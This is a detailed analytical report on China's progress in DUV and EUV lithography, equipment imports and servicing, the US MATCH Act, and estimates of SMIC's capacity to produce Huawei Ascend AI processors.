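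ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says in Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (October 2026) that Chinese scanner makers have not made significant progress and lack motivation. He has an obvious interest in saying so to investors, who briefly drove ASML's shares down by more than 8% after the July report. He is partly right about motivation, because a Chinese fab that can still import an ASML scanner has little commercial reason to use a worse one. But the state has its own reasons to pay for a domestic machine, and Potkin notes that such a machine would give chipmakers an alternative if Western governments restricted sales or servicing further.

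### How many wafers 25 machines could support

The production plan is specific enough for a rough calculation. The most wafers that a group of scanners can support is

wafers per month = machines × wafers exposed per hour × hours of operation per month ÷ exposures per wafer

The result depends on several assumptions, all of them uncertain:

- Aishengna delivers all 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027, and chipmakers use every one for 7 nm production.
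- Each machine exposes 200 wafers an hour, about 60% of the speed of ASML's current ones. Aishengna has published no figure.
- Each machine runs for all 720 hours of a 30-day month.
- Each 7 nm wafer needs 40 immersion exposures. This is an illustrative number, and the real one depends on the chip and on the fab's process.
- The scanners are accurate enough for every layer, and the fab never has to repeat an exposure.
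- The fab has enough of everything else, including dry scanners for the coarser layers and photoresist, most of it imported.

The 25 machines can then make 25 × 200 × 720 = 3.6 million exposures a month, enough for 90,000 wafers at 40 exposures each. At half the throughput, 100 wafers an hour, they could support 45,000. The table adds the effects of stoppages and of a process that needs more exposures.

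| Wafers exposed per hour | Share of hours in operation | Immersion exposures per wafer | Most 7 nm wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 40 | 90,000 |
| 100 | 100% | 40 | 45,000 |
| 100 | 50% | 40 | 22,500 |
| 100 | 50% | 60 | 15,000 |

These figures are upper limits for a fleet that does not yet exist. The five machines planned for 2026 could support at most a fifth as many wafers, and Hua Hong and CXMT probably want theirs for older logic chips and memory. Poor overlay would lower the limits further, because a fab that finds a pattern out of line can strip off the resist and print the layer again, which takes another pass through the scanner. If one exposure in five failed this check, each layer would need 1.25 passes on average, and the limit would fall from 90,000 wafers to 72,000.

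Errors that the fab misses, or finds only after etching, reduce the number of working chips instead. Korean experts cited in ANI's *China's DUV Tool Jolts Chip Industry, Yield Test Looms* (2026) expect two to three years of testing and initial yields of 10% to 20%, against the 90% they consider necessary for profitable mass production. At those initial yields, 45,000 wafers would give only as many working chips as 5,000 to 10,000 wafers at 90%. These yields are estimates rather than test results, and large AI processors can be worth making at yields well below 90%. In the simple model of 40 independent exposures, raising the yield from 10% to 20% up to 90% would require cutting failures from about one exposure in 20 to one in 380.

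Chinese scanners could be useful well before they reached that standard, because a fab could use them for the less demanding immersion layers and keep its ASML scanners for the rest. Even if they processed 100 wafers an hour and ran only half the time, 25 Chinese machines could do 20 of the 40 exposures on 45,000 wafers a month. Patterns from two different models are harder to line up than patterns from the same machine, because each scanner's lens distorts the image slightly differently. Still, this is probably the quickest way for a mediocre scanner to increase China's output of advanced chips.

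### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

An EUV scanner makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, about 50,000 times a second. The tin becomes a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a Chinese team completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. By December, the machine was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. After failing to match ASML's dimensions, the team built a much larger machine to get more power. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and research institutes involved.

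Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built the prototype by reverse engineering. People familiar with the project told Reuters that it would have been nearly impossible without them. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV scanners. The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers on the second-hand market, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. Two sources said the team also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Chinese engineers have thus made an EUV system produce light, but with foreign parts that Chinese suppliers may not be able to make.

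The Shenzhen machine needs much more light to make chips. Tom's Hardware reports that a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts of EUV power by combining a laser with an electrical discharge. ASML's production machines reach about 600 watts, so they can deliver the same dose of light in a sixth of the time. Another group, led by ASML's former head of light-source technology, Lin Nan, converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light. Commercial use requires about 5.5%, and at the lower efficiency the laser would need about 60% more power to produce the same output. Neither result necessarily describes the Shenzhen machine.

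The mirrors are at least as difficult. Even the best reflect only about 70% of EUV light, and the light may bounce off eleven surfaces between the source and the wafer, which would leave about 2% of it (0.7^11). With mirrors that reflected 65%, less than 1% would be left, and the scanner would run at under half the speed. The mirrors also have to be smooth enough to form an accurate image. ASML gets them from the German company Zeiss, and Reuters' sources named the lack of comparable optics as the main reason the prototype lags behind. An institute in Changchun made the machine operational by finding a way to bring the light into the optical system, but the machine's optics still need a lot of work.

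The exploding tin also leaves debris that can coat the nearest mirror, so a source that performs well in a short demonstration may weaken in continuous use. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that meaningful progress would require enough power, reliability and low contamination. He had no doubt that China could eventually achieve this. Even then, the team would need accurate stages, suitable masks and photoresist, and a fab able to determine whether the scanner caused a wafer's defects.

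ASML took 18 years to go from its first working prototype in 2001 to the first commercial chips in 2019. The AI Futures Project compares the Chinese machine with the cruder demonstration machines ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008, rather than with its first full prototype of 2010, because the Chinese machine depends so heavily on foreign parts. China could move faster than ASML did, since its engineers know which approaches worked. ASML, for instance, tried making its plasma from xenon before it settled on tin. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, although people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

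Another Chinese project, linked to Tsinghua University, would produce EUV light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres in circumference. The accelerator might deliver more power than tin plasma, but it is at a much earlier stage, and a lithography machine using it would still need mirrors, stages and masks.

### How far to trust the reports

Chinese lithography has a long record of announcements that led to little. In 2025 the city government of Hangzhou presented Xizhi, a machine that draws circuits with a beam of electrons, and Chinese media celebrated it as a way to do without ASML. Officials claimed it could draw lines 8 nm wide. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls it a useful research tool but says it cannot replace a scanner, because the beam has to trace the pattern point by point, while a scanner projects a whole pattern at once. Despite its excellent resolution, the machine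 is therefore far too slow for mass production.

CSIS also says such claims keep appearing because local governments, universities and companies compete for recognition and money from Beijing, and because national leaders can use good news to suggest that the export controls are failing. Rumours of Chinese scanners capable of 5 nm had circulated for years and proved false. In March 2025 Chinese media reported that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source ever confirmed this.

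The 2026 reports on Aishengna deserve more trust than these claims, although no one has verified the machines. The reports came from unnamed sources speaking to foreign journalists, and the company has sought no publicity. Potkin's source volunteered that the scanner was far behind ASML's, which someone boasting would be unlikely to do. The reports also describe the right kind of machine for mass production, name its buyers and give numbers for two years, so outsiders will be able to check them. The sources may still have leaked the news deliberately, since a domestic scanner might persuade Western governments that further controls are pointless.

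CSIS wrote that SMEE, China's leading supplier, made only older i-line machines and some DUV tools, and that Chinese efforts had not meaningfully narrowed the gap. If the reports of a company building immersion scanners for three large chipmakers are right, the gap has since narrowed. The merger of teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng would also partly address CSIS's complaint that state funding produces fragmented and duplicated projects, although Naura has now begun to develop lithography machines too.

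CSIS's distinction between building a machine and producing chips with it in volume still applies. JP Morgan's analysts made the same point about Aishengna in the Reuters article, and nobody outside the project has yet seen figures for overlay, throughput or yield. The AI Futures Project advises watching what chipmakers do with the machines instead of what toolmakers announce. If SMIC tested its first Aishengna scanners and then put many more on its production lines, that would be better evidence than any published specification, because SMIC would be risking its own wafers on them.

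## The foreign machines, parts and servicing Chinese fabs still need

Fabs in China still buy foreign scanners while SMIC tests its first Chinese ones. Lithography machines were the largest category of equipment imports in 2025, according to *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026), by the American policy group Silverado. Silverado puts total imports at $51.1 billion, a record and 4% more than in 2024. Chinese toolmakers also gained market share that year.

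### How imports and the domestic share can both rise

If fabs spend D on equipment in a year and the localisation rate is s, then

imports = (1 − s) × D

Bernstein estimates that fabs in China spent $36.8 billion on wafer fab equipment in 2023 and bought 14% of it from Chinese firms, so imports were about $31.6 billion (0.86 × 36.8). In 2025 they spent $49.7 billion and bought 21% from Chinese firms, so imports were about $39.3 billion (0.79 × 49.7). Imports rose by 24% even though the foreign share fell from 86% to 79%, because total spending grew by 35%.

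Imports fall only when the market grows too slowly to make up for the shrinking foreign share. Even if the Chinese share rose from 21% to 30% in one year, foreign suppliers would sell more than the year before if the market grew by over 13%. Bernstein forecasts that Chinese firms will supply 43% of equipment in 2028, but that imports that year will still be about 12% above their 2025 level.

Bernstein's import figure for 2025, $39.2 billion, is much lower than Silverado's. Both figures come from Chinese customs records, and the most likely reason for the gap is that Bernstein counts only machines that process wafers. Bernstein and Silverado both report that imports grew by 3% or 4%.

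That growth stopped in early 2026, when Bernstein found that imports over four months were 13% lower than a year earlier. If imports stayed that low, they would total about $34 billion for the year. With the $15 billion of Chinese sales that Bernstein expects, the localisation rate would be about 31%, five points above Bernstein's forecast. But these machines are so expensive that a few dozen scanners arriving in May instead of April can noticeably change the total for such a short period.

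### What customs data hide

Customs records greatly understate how much China buys from American companies. The Nikkei Asia analysis that KrASIA reprinted sorts China's 2025 imports by the country that shipped them.

| Shipped from | Imports in 2025 | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $5.7 billion | Up more than 17% |
| Malaysia | $3.4 billion | More than doubled |
| United States | About $2 billion | Down more than 34% |

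Direct American shipments to China were the lowest since 2017. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had nearly $19 billion in revenue from China in fiscal 2025, more than nine times the value of those shipments. Needham analyst Charles Shi told Nikkei that shipments from Southeast Asia grew mainly because American toolmakers had expanded their factories there. Lam is building up production in Malaysia, and Applied Materials and KLA manufacture in Singapore.

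China's equipment imports from Singapore, Malaysia and the United States totaled $11.1 billion, so even if the three companies had made all of that equipment, $8 billion of their revenue would remain unexplained. Part of the remainder is probably servicing, which customs data do not count as machine imports, and part is probably equipment from factories in other countries. The companies' fiscal years also differ from the calendar year. Silverado puts the United States' share of China's imports at 9%, or about $4.6 billion, more than double Nikkei's figure. The two may count different customs categories, but on either figure, direct shipments from the United States are a small part of American firms' revenue in China.

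Moving a factory to Malaysia does not exempt its machines from US export controls. BIS has claimed jurisdiction over many machines made there, including those made by American companies' subsidiaries. The decline in direct shipments is therefore poor evidence that China has become less exposed to US controls.

Japan and the Netherlands are the largest sources of imports by place of shipment. From 2020 to 2025, China imported more than $42 billion of equipment from Japan and $35 billion from the Netherlands, according to KrASIA. China Economic Review's *Japan’s chip exports to China rise in 2025 despite geopolitics* (2026) reports that Japanese shipments fell in 2025, which is consistent with the 20% drop in Tokyo Electron's revenue from China.

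### Who bought the machines

The most detailed evidence on buyers comes from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which studies US competition with the party. In 2025 it obtained sales data from the five largest toolmakers: Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Their combined revenue from China was $38 billion in fiscal 2024, which was 66% more than in 2022 and made up 39% of their worldwide revenue. State-owned companies paid 69% of the China revenue.

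Eight companies were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. Five of the eight are on at least one US government list of companies that raise security concerns. They are SMIC's Beijing unit, YMTC, and three firms that the committee links to Huawei: SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn.

Once such companies were listed, American toolmakers sold less to them and Dutch and Japanese competitors sold more. In 2024 the three American firms together sold $786 million of equipment to customers already on a list, 56% less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, and their combined sales to listed customers had more than tripled since 2022. The committee does not allege that any of these sales broke the law. Dutch and Japanese firms usually need no American licence, and some of the lists restrict investment rather than exports.

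The House Select Committee on the CCP also argues that listing individual companies shifts sales to unlisted ones. Lam's revenue from customers already on a list fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Its revenue from all companies listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion over the same period, so the growth came from customers not yet listed. The committee thinks these firms were replacing the restricted ones. But they may have been equipping new fabs they would have built anyway, and sales figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

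A listing did not always stop American sales either. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were still pending or were returned without a decision. BIS approved 39 of another toolmaker's 66 applications and denied five. The committee considers it very likely that these machines were for older chips, since SMIC's listing set strict terms only for equipment unique to advanced nodes.

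The same investigation shows how quickly China built up its stock of Dutch scanners. The table gives China's share of ASML's lithography sales, by number of machines.

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

ASML supplies about 130 immersion scanners in a typical year, so a 70% share means roughly 90 machines in 2024. That is more than three times as many as the Shanghai company Aishengna plans to build in 2026 and 2027 together. Chinese orders for the newer NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero after the Dutch government restricted those models, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. The buyers said they wanted the 1980i for older chips, but it can also make 7 nm chips.

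China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen from 36% in 2024 to 29.1% in 2025, and IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) puts it at about a fifth. This does not prove that Chinese fabs are buying fewer scanners, because ASML's sales elsewhere may have grown faster. Either way, the machines from the earlier buying spree are already in China.

### Machines in crates, parts on shelves

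No public inventory shows how much of this equipment is still in storage. CSIS concluded that many machines bought by 2024 had probably not been installed, and the jump in orders for the NXT:1980i looks like buying ahead of a ban. American legislators expect more stockpiling, and a draft of the MATCH Act lets officials extend its deadline only if they report what they have done to prevent it during the delay.

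The five large toolmakers' revenue from China was about $15 billion higher in 2024 than in 2022, which allows a rough estimate of how much fabs stockpiled. If fabs had installed only as much in 2024 as they bought in 2022 and stored the rest, that year's surplus would last them eight months at the 2022 pace. The real surplus was surely smaller, since fabs were expanding and some of the money paid for servicing, but they may have stockpiled in other years too.

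A reserve big enough to replace several years of imports is much harder to believe. Bernstein's estimates imply that fabs in China bought about $200 billion of foreign wafer fab equipment from 2017 to 2025. To cover three years of imports at the 2025 rate, they would need to have kept $118 billion of it unused in storage, which is well over half of the total.

A three-year stock of spare parts is more plausible. Assuming a fab spends 5% of a machine's price on parts each year, three years' supply would cost 15% of the price, or about $30 billion for all the foreign machines bought since 2017. But the stock is only useful until the first essential part runs out. Fabs can plan for parts that wear at a steady rate, but they can't predict which circuit board or motor will fail, and keeping a spare of everything would cost nearly as much as a second machine.

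An industry executive told Nikkei that Chinese chipmakers were already taking consumable parts from one machine to repair another, according to KrASIA. This suggests that some parts are scarce, though one unnamed executive's account is not enough to show how many.

Stockpiling also moves the localisation rate, first down and then up. Suppose that fabs install $34.2 billion of foreign machines every year and buy another $10.5 billion from Chinese firms. In the first year they import an extra $5 billion of foreign machines and store them, so imports are $39.2 billion and the rate is 21%. The next year they install the stored machines and import only $29.2 billion. The rate rises to 26%, even though Chinese firms sell no more than before and the fabs install the same amount of equipment. Stockpiling could explain some of the fall in imports in early 2026. The fall was largest in lithography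 and inspection, where fabs had the most reason to stockpile.

### Inside a Chinese machine

China depends on imports of finished machines, and its own toolmakers also buy foreign components. An etching machine, for example, is a vacuum chamber with specialised equipment attached. Pumps remove the air, and valves and flow controllers let in exact amounts of corrosive gas. A radio-frequency generator turns the gas into plasma, and if its power drifts, the depth of the etch changes. A ceramic plate called an electrostatic chuck holds the wafer flat by electric attraction and controls its temperature.

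In June 2026 the MATCH Act's sponsor proposed a version that names components for officials to examine as possible chokepoints (the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026)). It gives these examples:

| Component | What it does | Machines that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Electrostatic chuck | Holds the wafer and controls its temperature | Etching, deposition |
| Radio-frequency generator | Supplies the power for the plasma | Etching, deposition, resist removal |
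| Impedance-matching network | Keeps that power from reflecting back to the generator | The same machines |
| Deep-ultraviolet light source | Produces the light for the exposure | DUV scanners |
| Optics | Shape and focus the light | Scanners, inspection |
| Lasers | Light up defects or heat a target | Inspection, EUV light sources |

The list shows where American legislators think China is weak, but the amendment leaves it to a later review to decide whether Chinese firms can make these parts. An executive from a Taiwanese equipment company who visited the Semicon China trade fair told Nikkei that every foreign tool, material and component has a Chinese version, though it may be less durable, reliable or precise. Durability is most of the difficulty in making a part that has to survive hot plasma for months.

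Optics are the clearest weakness. Zeiss is the only supplier of lenses and mirrors for ASML's scanners. In its 2024 annual report, quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, ASML warns that it would effectively have to cease business if Zeiss stopped supplying it. Chinese scanner makers have no equivalent supplier. ZETOP, an affiliate of the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier, makes advanced optical equipment, but the committee says the lack of optics comparable to Zeiss's has driven Chinese firms to less efficient designs.

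Localisation rates do not subtract the imported components in Chinese machines. If those components made up 30% of the price of an average Chinese machine, the Chinese content of fabs' purchases in 2025 would be about 15% (21% × 0.7). Even that figure would understate the dependence, because a toolmaker that lacks one imported generator cannot deliver an etching machine.

The United States has strictly controlled component exports since October 2022, but firms in other countries can often supply substitutes. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Nikkei that Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List cannot get American parts but can replace many of them with European and Japanese ones. Alex Rubin, a former China analyst at the CIA, compared the industry to China's C919 airliner, which a Chinese company assembles from many American and European parts. The comparison suggests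 that component controls could stop production of machines that already count as domestic. The controls would work only if the countries that make the substitutes joined in. They would also give Chinese component makers captive customers, as earlier controls did for Chinese toolmakers.

Materials raise a similar problem, because Japanese companies make most of the world's advanced photoresist. Photoresist typically spoils within about a year, so a fab cannot store a long supply. Switching brands is slow because each resist responds slightly differently to light and heat, and engineers have to adjust every layer that uses it. A cut-off would stop a line within months even if all its machines were working. Another SiCarrier affiliate, Cornerstone, began making chip chemicals, including photoresist, in China in 2022.

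### Keeping the installed machines running

The foreign machines already in China need regular servicing. The original text of the MATCH Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), has a definition of servicing that describes this work fairly well. It includes installation, calibration, repair, diagnosis, software updates, training and help with adjusting the manufacturing process, whether remote or on site.

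ASML runs one of its main repair centres in Beijing and was upgrading it in 2025, according to news reports that the House Select Committee on the CCP cites. In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied for American licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure or SiEn. BIS had approved none of the applications that the committee saw. The repairs may still have gone ahead, because ASML can send most parts from the Netherlands without an American licence.

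If foreign servicing stopped, fabs would probably first run short of parts that are designed to wear out. Plasma eats away the rings and liners inside an etching chamber within weeks or months. These are relatively simple pieces of silicon, quartz and ceramic, so Chinese suppliers have the best chance of copying them. The discharge chamber in a scanner's laser is harder to copy. If a chamber lasts 60 billion pulses and the laser fires 6,000 times a second, it would wear out after about 116 days of continuous firing. The laser pauses between exposures, so the chamber lasts longer than that, but a busy scanner still needs a new one every year or so.

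Without the maker's servicing, scanners would probably lose accuracy before they stopped working. Their stages, lenses and sensors drift, and the maker's engineers recalibrate them using their own software and reference data. Advanced fabs tolerate the least overlay error, so their yields would fall first, while an older fab could still get adequate results from the same model of scanner.

Fabs could keep some machines running by stripping others for parts. If 20 scanners each lack a different part, parts from one can restart the other 19, but this doesn't help if all 20 lack the same part. Stripping machines therefore works well for random breakdowns but badly for parts that wear out in every machine at about the same age, such as laser chambers.

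YMTC's experience suggests that a chipmaker can survive losing only American servicing. American engineers have needed a licence to support its advanced production since October 2022, yet its first two fabs still run largely on Western equipment. However, YMTC could still get Dutch and Japanese help with machines from those countries, and the flash memory it makes depends less on lithography than advanced logic does. No Chinese fab has yet had to run without any foreign servicing, which is what the MATCH Act is meant to bring about.

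### The MATCH Act

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026 with sponsors from both parties, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. The April text tells the US government to ask allies to ban sales of certain machines and components to all of China, and to refuse supplies and servicing to a set of named or advanced facilities. Those facilities include the fabs of SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Huawei and Hua Hong, as well as every Chinese toolmaker, so the bill would cut off foreign components as well as foreign machines.

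The countrywide ban in the April text covers all immersion DUV scanners "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", which would end sales of the older models that fabs can still buy with a Dutch licence. It also covers several kinds of etching and deposition machines. Whether the text covers photoresist is less certain. It adds materials to the countrywide ban only if they already need a licence, but its rule for the listed facilities applies to any item that American regulations can be made to cover.

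If allies do not act in time, the United States applies the controls to their companies itself. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains the legal basis, the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which Washington claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. A company that defied the rule could in theory lose access to that technology, pay fines or have assets seized. The bill also lowers the threshold for American content to zero from 25%, the level that had kept ASML's EUV scanner outside American rules. A machine would then fall under the rules if it contained a single controlled American part or a chip made with American tools.

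The deadline has changed twice. The April text gave allies 150 days, with a possible extension of 90. The June amendment allowed 240 days plus 60, and it softened the rule on servicing from automatic refusal to a licence requirement. The defence bill that Congress published on 8 December returned to 150 days but kept the milder wording on servicing, according to Stan. The bill exempts factories in China that belong to foreign companies, such as Samsung's, and it expires after five years. The softer servicing rule could matter a great deal, because it lets officials grant licences instead of refusing them automatically.

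A deadline gives Chinese fabs time to stock up. At the 2025 rate, they would import about $16 billion of wafer fab equipment in 150 days. They would certainly try to buy more, but toolmakers already have long delivery times and could not speed them up much.

The Dutch government objects mainly to the way the bill would bind Dutch companies. It called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026) and also cited the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament the bill goes "way too far". The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. China's government denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US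 chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

Estimates of ASML's lost sales run as high as $9 billion (IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026)). The House Select Committee on the CCP responds by quoting ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, who said that if China could not expand, chipmakers would build the fabs somewhere else after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". That is a reasonable expectation for new machines, especially during a worldwide equipment shortage, but not for servicing, because customers elsewhere will not pay ASML to maintain scanners in China.

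ASML has also told Dutch members of parliament that the restrictions could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. On backfiring, the committee replies that China already spends as much on its toolmakers as they can absorb, so a ban would not make it try harder. But the toolmakers have needed more than money, and a ban on immersion scanners would give Aishengna the customers and production data that SMEE never had. ASML is probably right that the act would speed up Chinese lithography. Whether that outweighs the immediate loss of ASML's machines and engineers depends on how good the Chinese scanners are.

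The news site Semafor reported in August that the White House also opposed the bill and two related ones on AI chips. Support in Congress grew during the autumn, after a controversy over the possible smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the three bills to the annual defence package (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Senator Ruben Gallego still thought the MATCH Act was too broad and said it might slip to 2027, but the House and Senate drafts that appeared on 8 December both contained it.

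Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. Neither chamber had voted when Sjoerdsma flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against the act. If it becomes law by the end of the year, the allies' 150 days will run out around the end of May 2027.

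## From machines to AI chips

If the MATCH Act becomes law, its effect on Chinese AI will depend largely on how many processors Chinese fabs can make with the machines they already have. The basic calculation is

computing power per year = wafers used for AI chips per year × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per processor × packaging yield × performance per processor

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and many large AI processors now combine two of them in one package. Packaging yield is the share of assembled processors that work. Memory sets a second limit:

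processors per year ≤ working memory stacks per year × packaging yield ÷ stacks per processor

Most AI processors use stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Doubling a fab's yield does not increase the number of finished processors if there is no HBM for the additional chips.

### SMIC's advanced capacity

SMIC makes most of China's advanced logic chips, on successive versions of its 7 nm-class process called N+1, N+2 and N+3. Its customers include Huawei, which designs phone processors and the Ascend AI processors. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis calls these figures conservative. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) estimates that SMIC has enough ASML scanners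 for about 70,000 wafers a month, split evenly between two fabs in Shanghai. The article also projects that, with new lines at Hua Hong and at Huawei's own fabs, China's total will approach 100,000 by the end of 2026.

The production lines outside SMIC are the most uncertain. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, but outsiders know little about what its fabs produce. Hua Hong's prospects are clearer. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on government orders.

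New capacity takes a long time to produce finished processors. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from starting the wafer to finishing the package, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. Ascend chips finished in 2026 therefore came from wafers that SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026, when it had less capacity than it has now.

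### What the Kirin 9030 shows about N+3

The best public evidence on SMIC's newest process, N+3, is a teardown of a phone chip. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (TechInsights, December 2025) reported that SMIC had used N+3 to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. TechInsights cut the chip open, measured its structures and found that N+3 was denser than N+2 but still well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. American Affairs mentions rumours in China that any real 5 nm-class chips came from TSMC through intermediaries. The teardown rules that out for the Kirin 9030, but not for other chips.

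Ahmad and Wagner also took the chip apart and counted 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. The closest wires in SMIC's N+3 process are 32.5 nm apart, compared with 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop processors. N+3 is still not better than N6, because TSMC reaches nearly the same density with wires about 40 nm apart, which need only double patterning. SMIC's tightest layer needs quadruple patterning, which coats the sides of the lines with a film twice instead of once. The second round adds cost and leaves less room for alignment errors.

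Analysts disagree about the source of the density gain. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* reports TechInsights' view that SMIC changed little about the transistors themselves. But Ahmad and Wagner measured transistor gates spaced 9.5% closer together than on N+2. They think a further version, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, but only with more quadruple patterning.

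The chip is also inefficient. Apple's low-power core does 20% more work on whole-number calculations than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Huawei's design accounts for some of that gap and the older process for the rest. The inefficiency shortens a phone's battery life and would raise a data centre's electricity bill.

### Why a phone process may fail for AI processors

N+3 can produce a good phone chip, but TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that the process will not be viable for data-centre AI processors. It is new and pushes DUV lithography to its limits, so the much larger AI chips would have low yields.

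The simple yield formula, yield = e^(−A×D), quantifies this argument, with A as the die's area and D as the number of fatal defects per unit area. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, gives the example of the Kirin 9020, an earlier phone chip of 137 mm². If 70% of those chips work, the wafer has about 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre. The table applies that defect rate to larger dies. It uses a standard approximation for the number of dies per wafer, which accounts for incomplete dies at the edge.

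| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Half of an Ascend 950 | About 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Half of an Ascend 910C | About 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| One very large die | 800 mm² | 65 | 12% | 8 |

Huawei has avoided making the very large dies that TechInsights considers. TechInsights is right about those, since a wafer that gives 321 phone chips gives only eight of them. Huawei's main AI processor of 2025, the 910C, combined two dies of about 665 mm², and the Ascend 950 of 2026 combines two of about 400 mm². If Huawei tests the dies before packaging, it can discard the bad ones and pair the good ones. One wafer then supplies enough dies for 25 processors, each with 800 mm² of silicon, three times as many as if each processor were a single die. Another TechInsights analysis, *The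 $100 Billion Question*, accepts that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give reasonable yields and large volumes.

The formula underestimates yields on large dies, because real defects tend to cluster and manufacturers can switch off faulty sections. The bigger uncertainty is the 70%, which Epoch AI assumed rather than measured. According to TrendForce, N+2, the process used for the Kirin 9020, still has the best stability and yield of SMIC's advanced processes. Yields on N+3 may therefore be lower, but they are unlikely to be drastically lower, because Epoch AI believes that SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on N+3 and that one version was in volume production by early 2026. If only 20% of phone chips worked, the yield on 400 mm² dies would be about 1%, too low to mass-produce the 950.

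### The calculation for 2026

In their baseline forecast, Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to use at most 20,000 wafers a month for Ascend dies. The calculation below starts from that figure and assumes that all the processors are Ascend 950s. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 processor from 2022. Epoch AI rates the 950 at about half an H100. The calculation also uses a packaging yield of 80%, which Epoch AI assumed for earlier Ascends.

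| Step | Assumption | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 20,000 a month, a third of SMIC's 2026 capacity | 240,000 |
| Working dies | 50 per wafer | 12 million |
| Sets of dies | Two per processor | 6 million |
| Working processors | 80% survive packaging | 4.8 million |
| Computing power | 0.5 H100-equivalents each | 2.4 million H100-equivalents |

The 4.8 million is close to Patel and colleagues' own calculation that Huawei could make over five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM.

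It doesn't have nearly enough. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei can get memory for about 1.5 million processors:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, which uses slower memory that a Chinese company could supply
- 430,000 of the older 910C, with foreign HBM from stockpiles or smuggling
- 240,000 of the 950DT with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 of the 950DT with smuggled HBM

Memory therefore cuts possible output by more than two-thirds. Without foreign HBM, the total falls to 990,000 processors, and Chinese HBM alone supports a twentieth of the 4.8 million.

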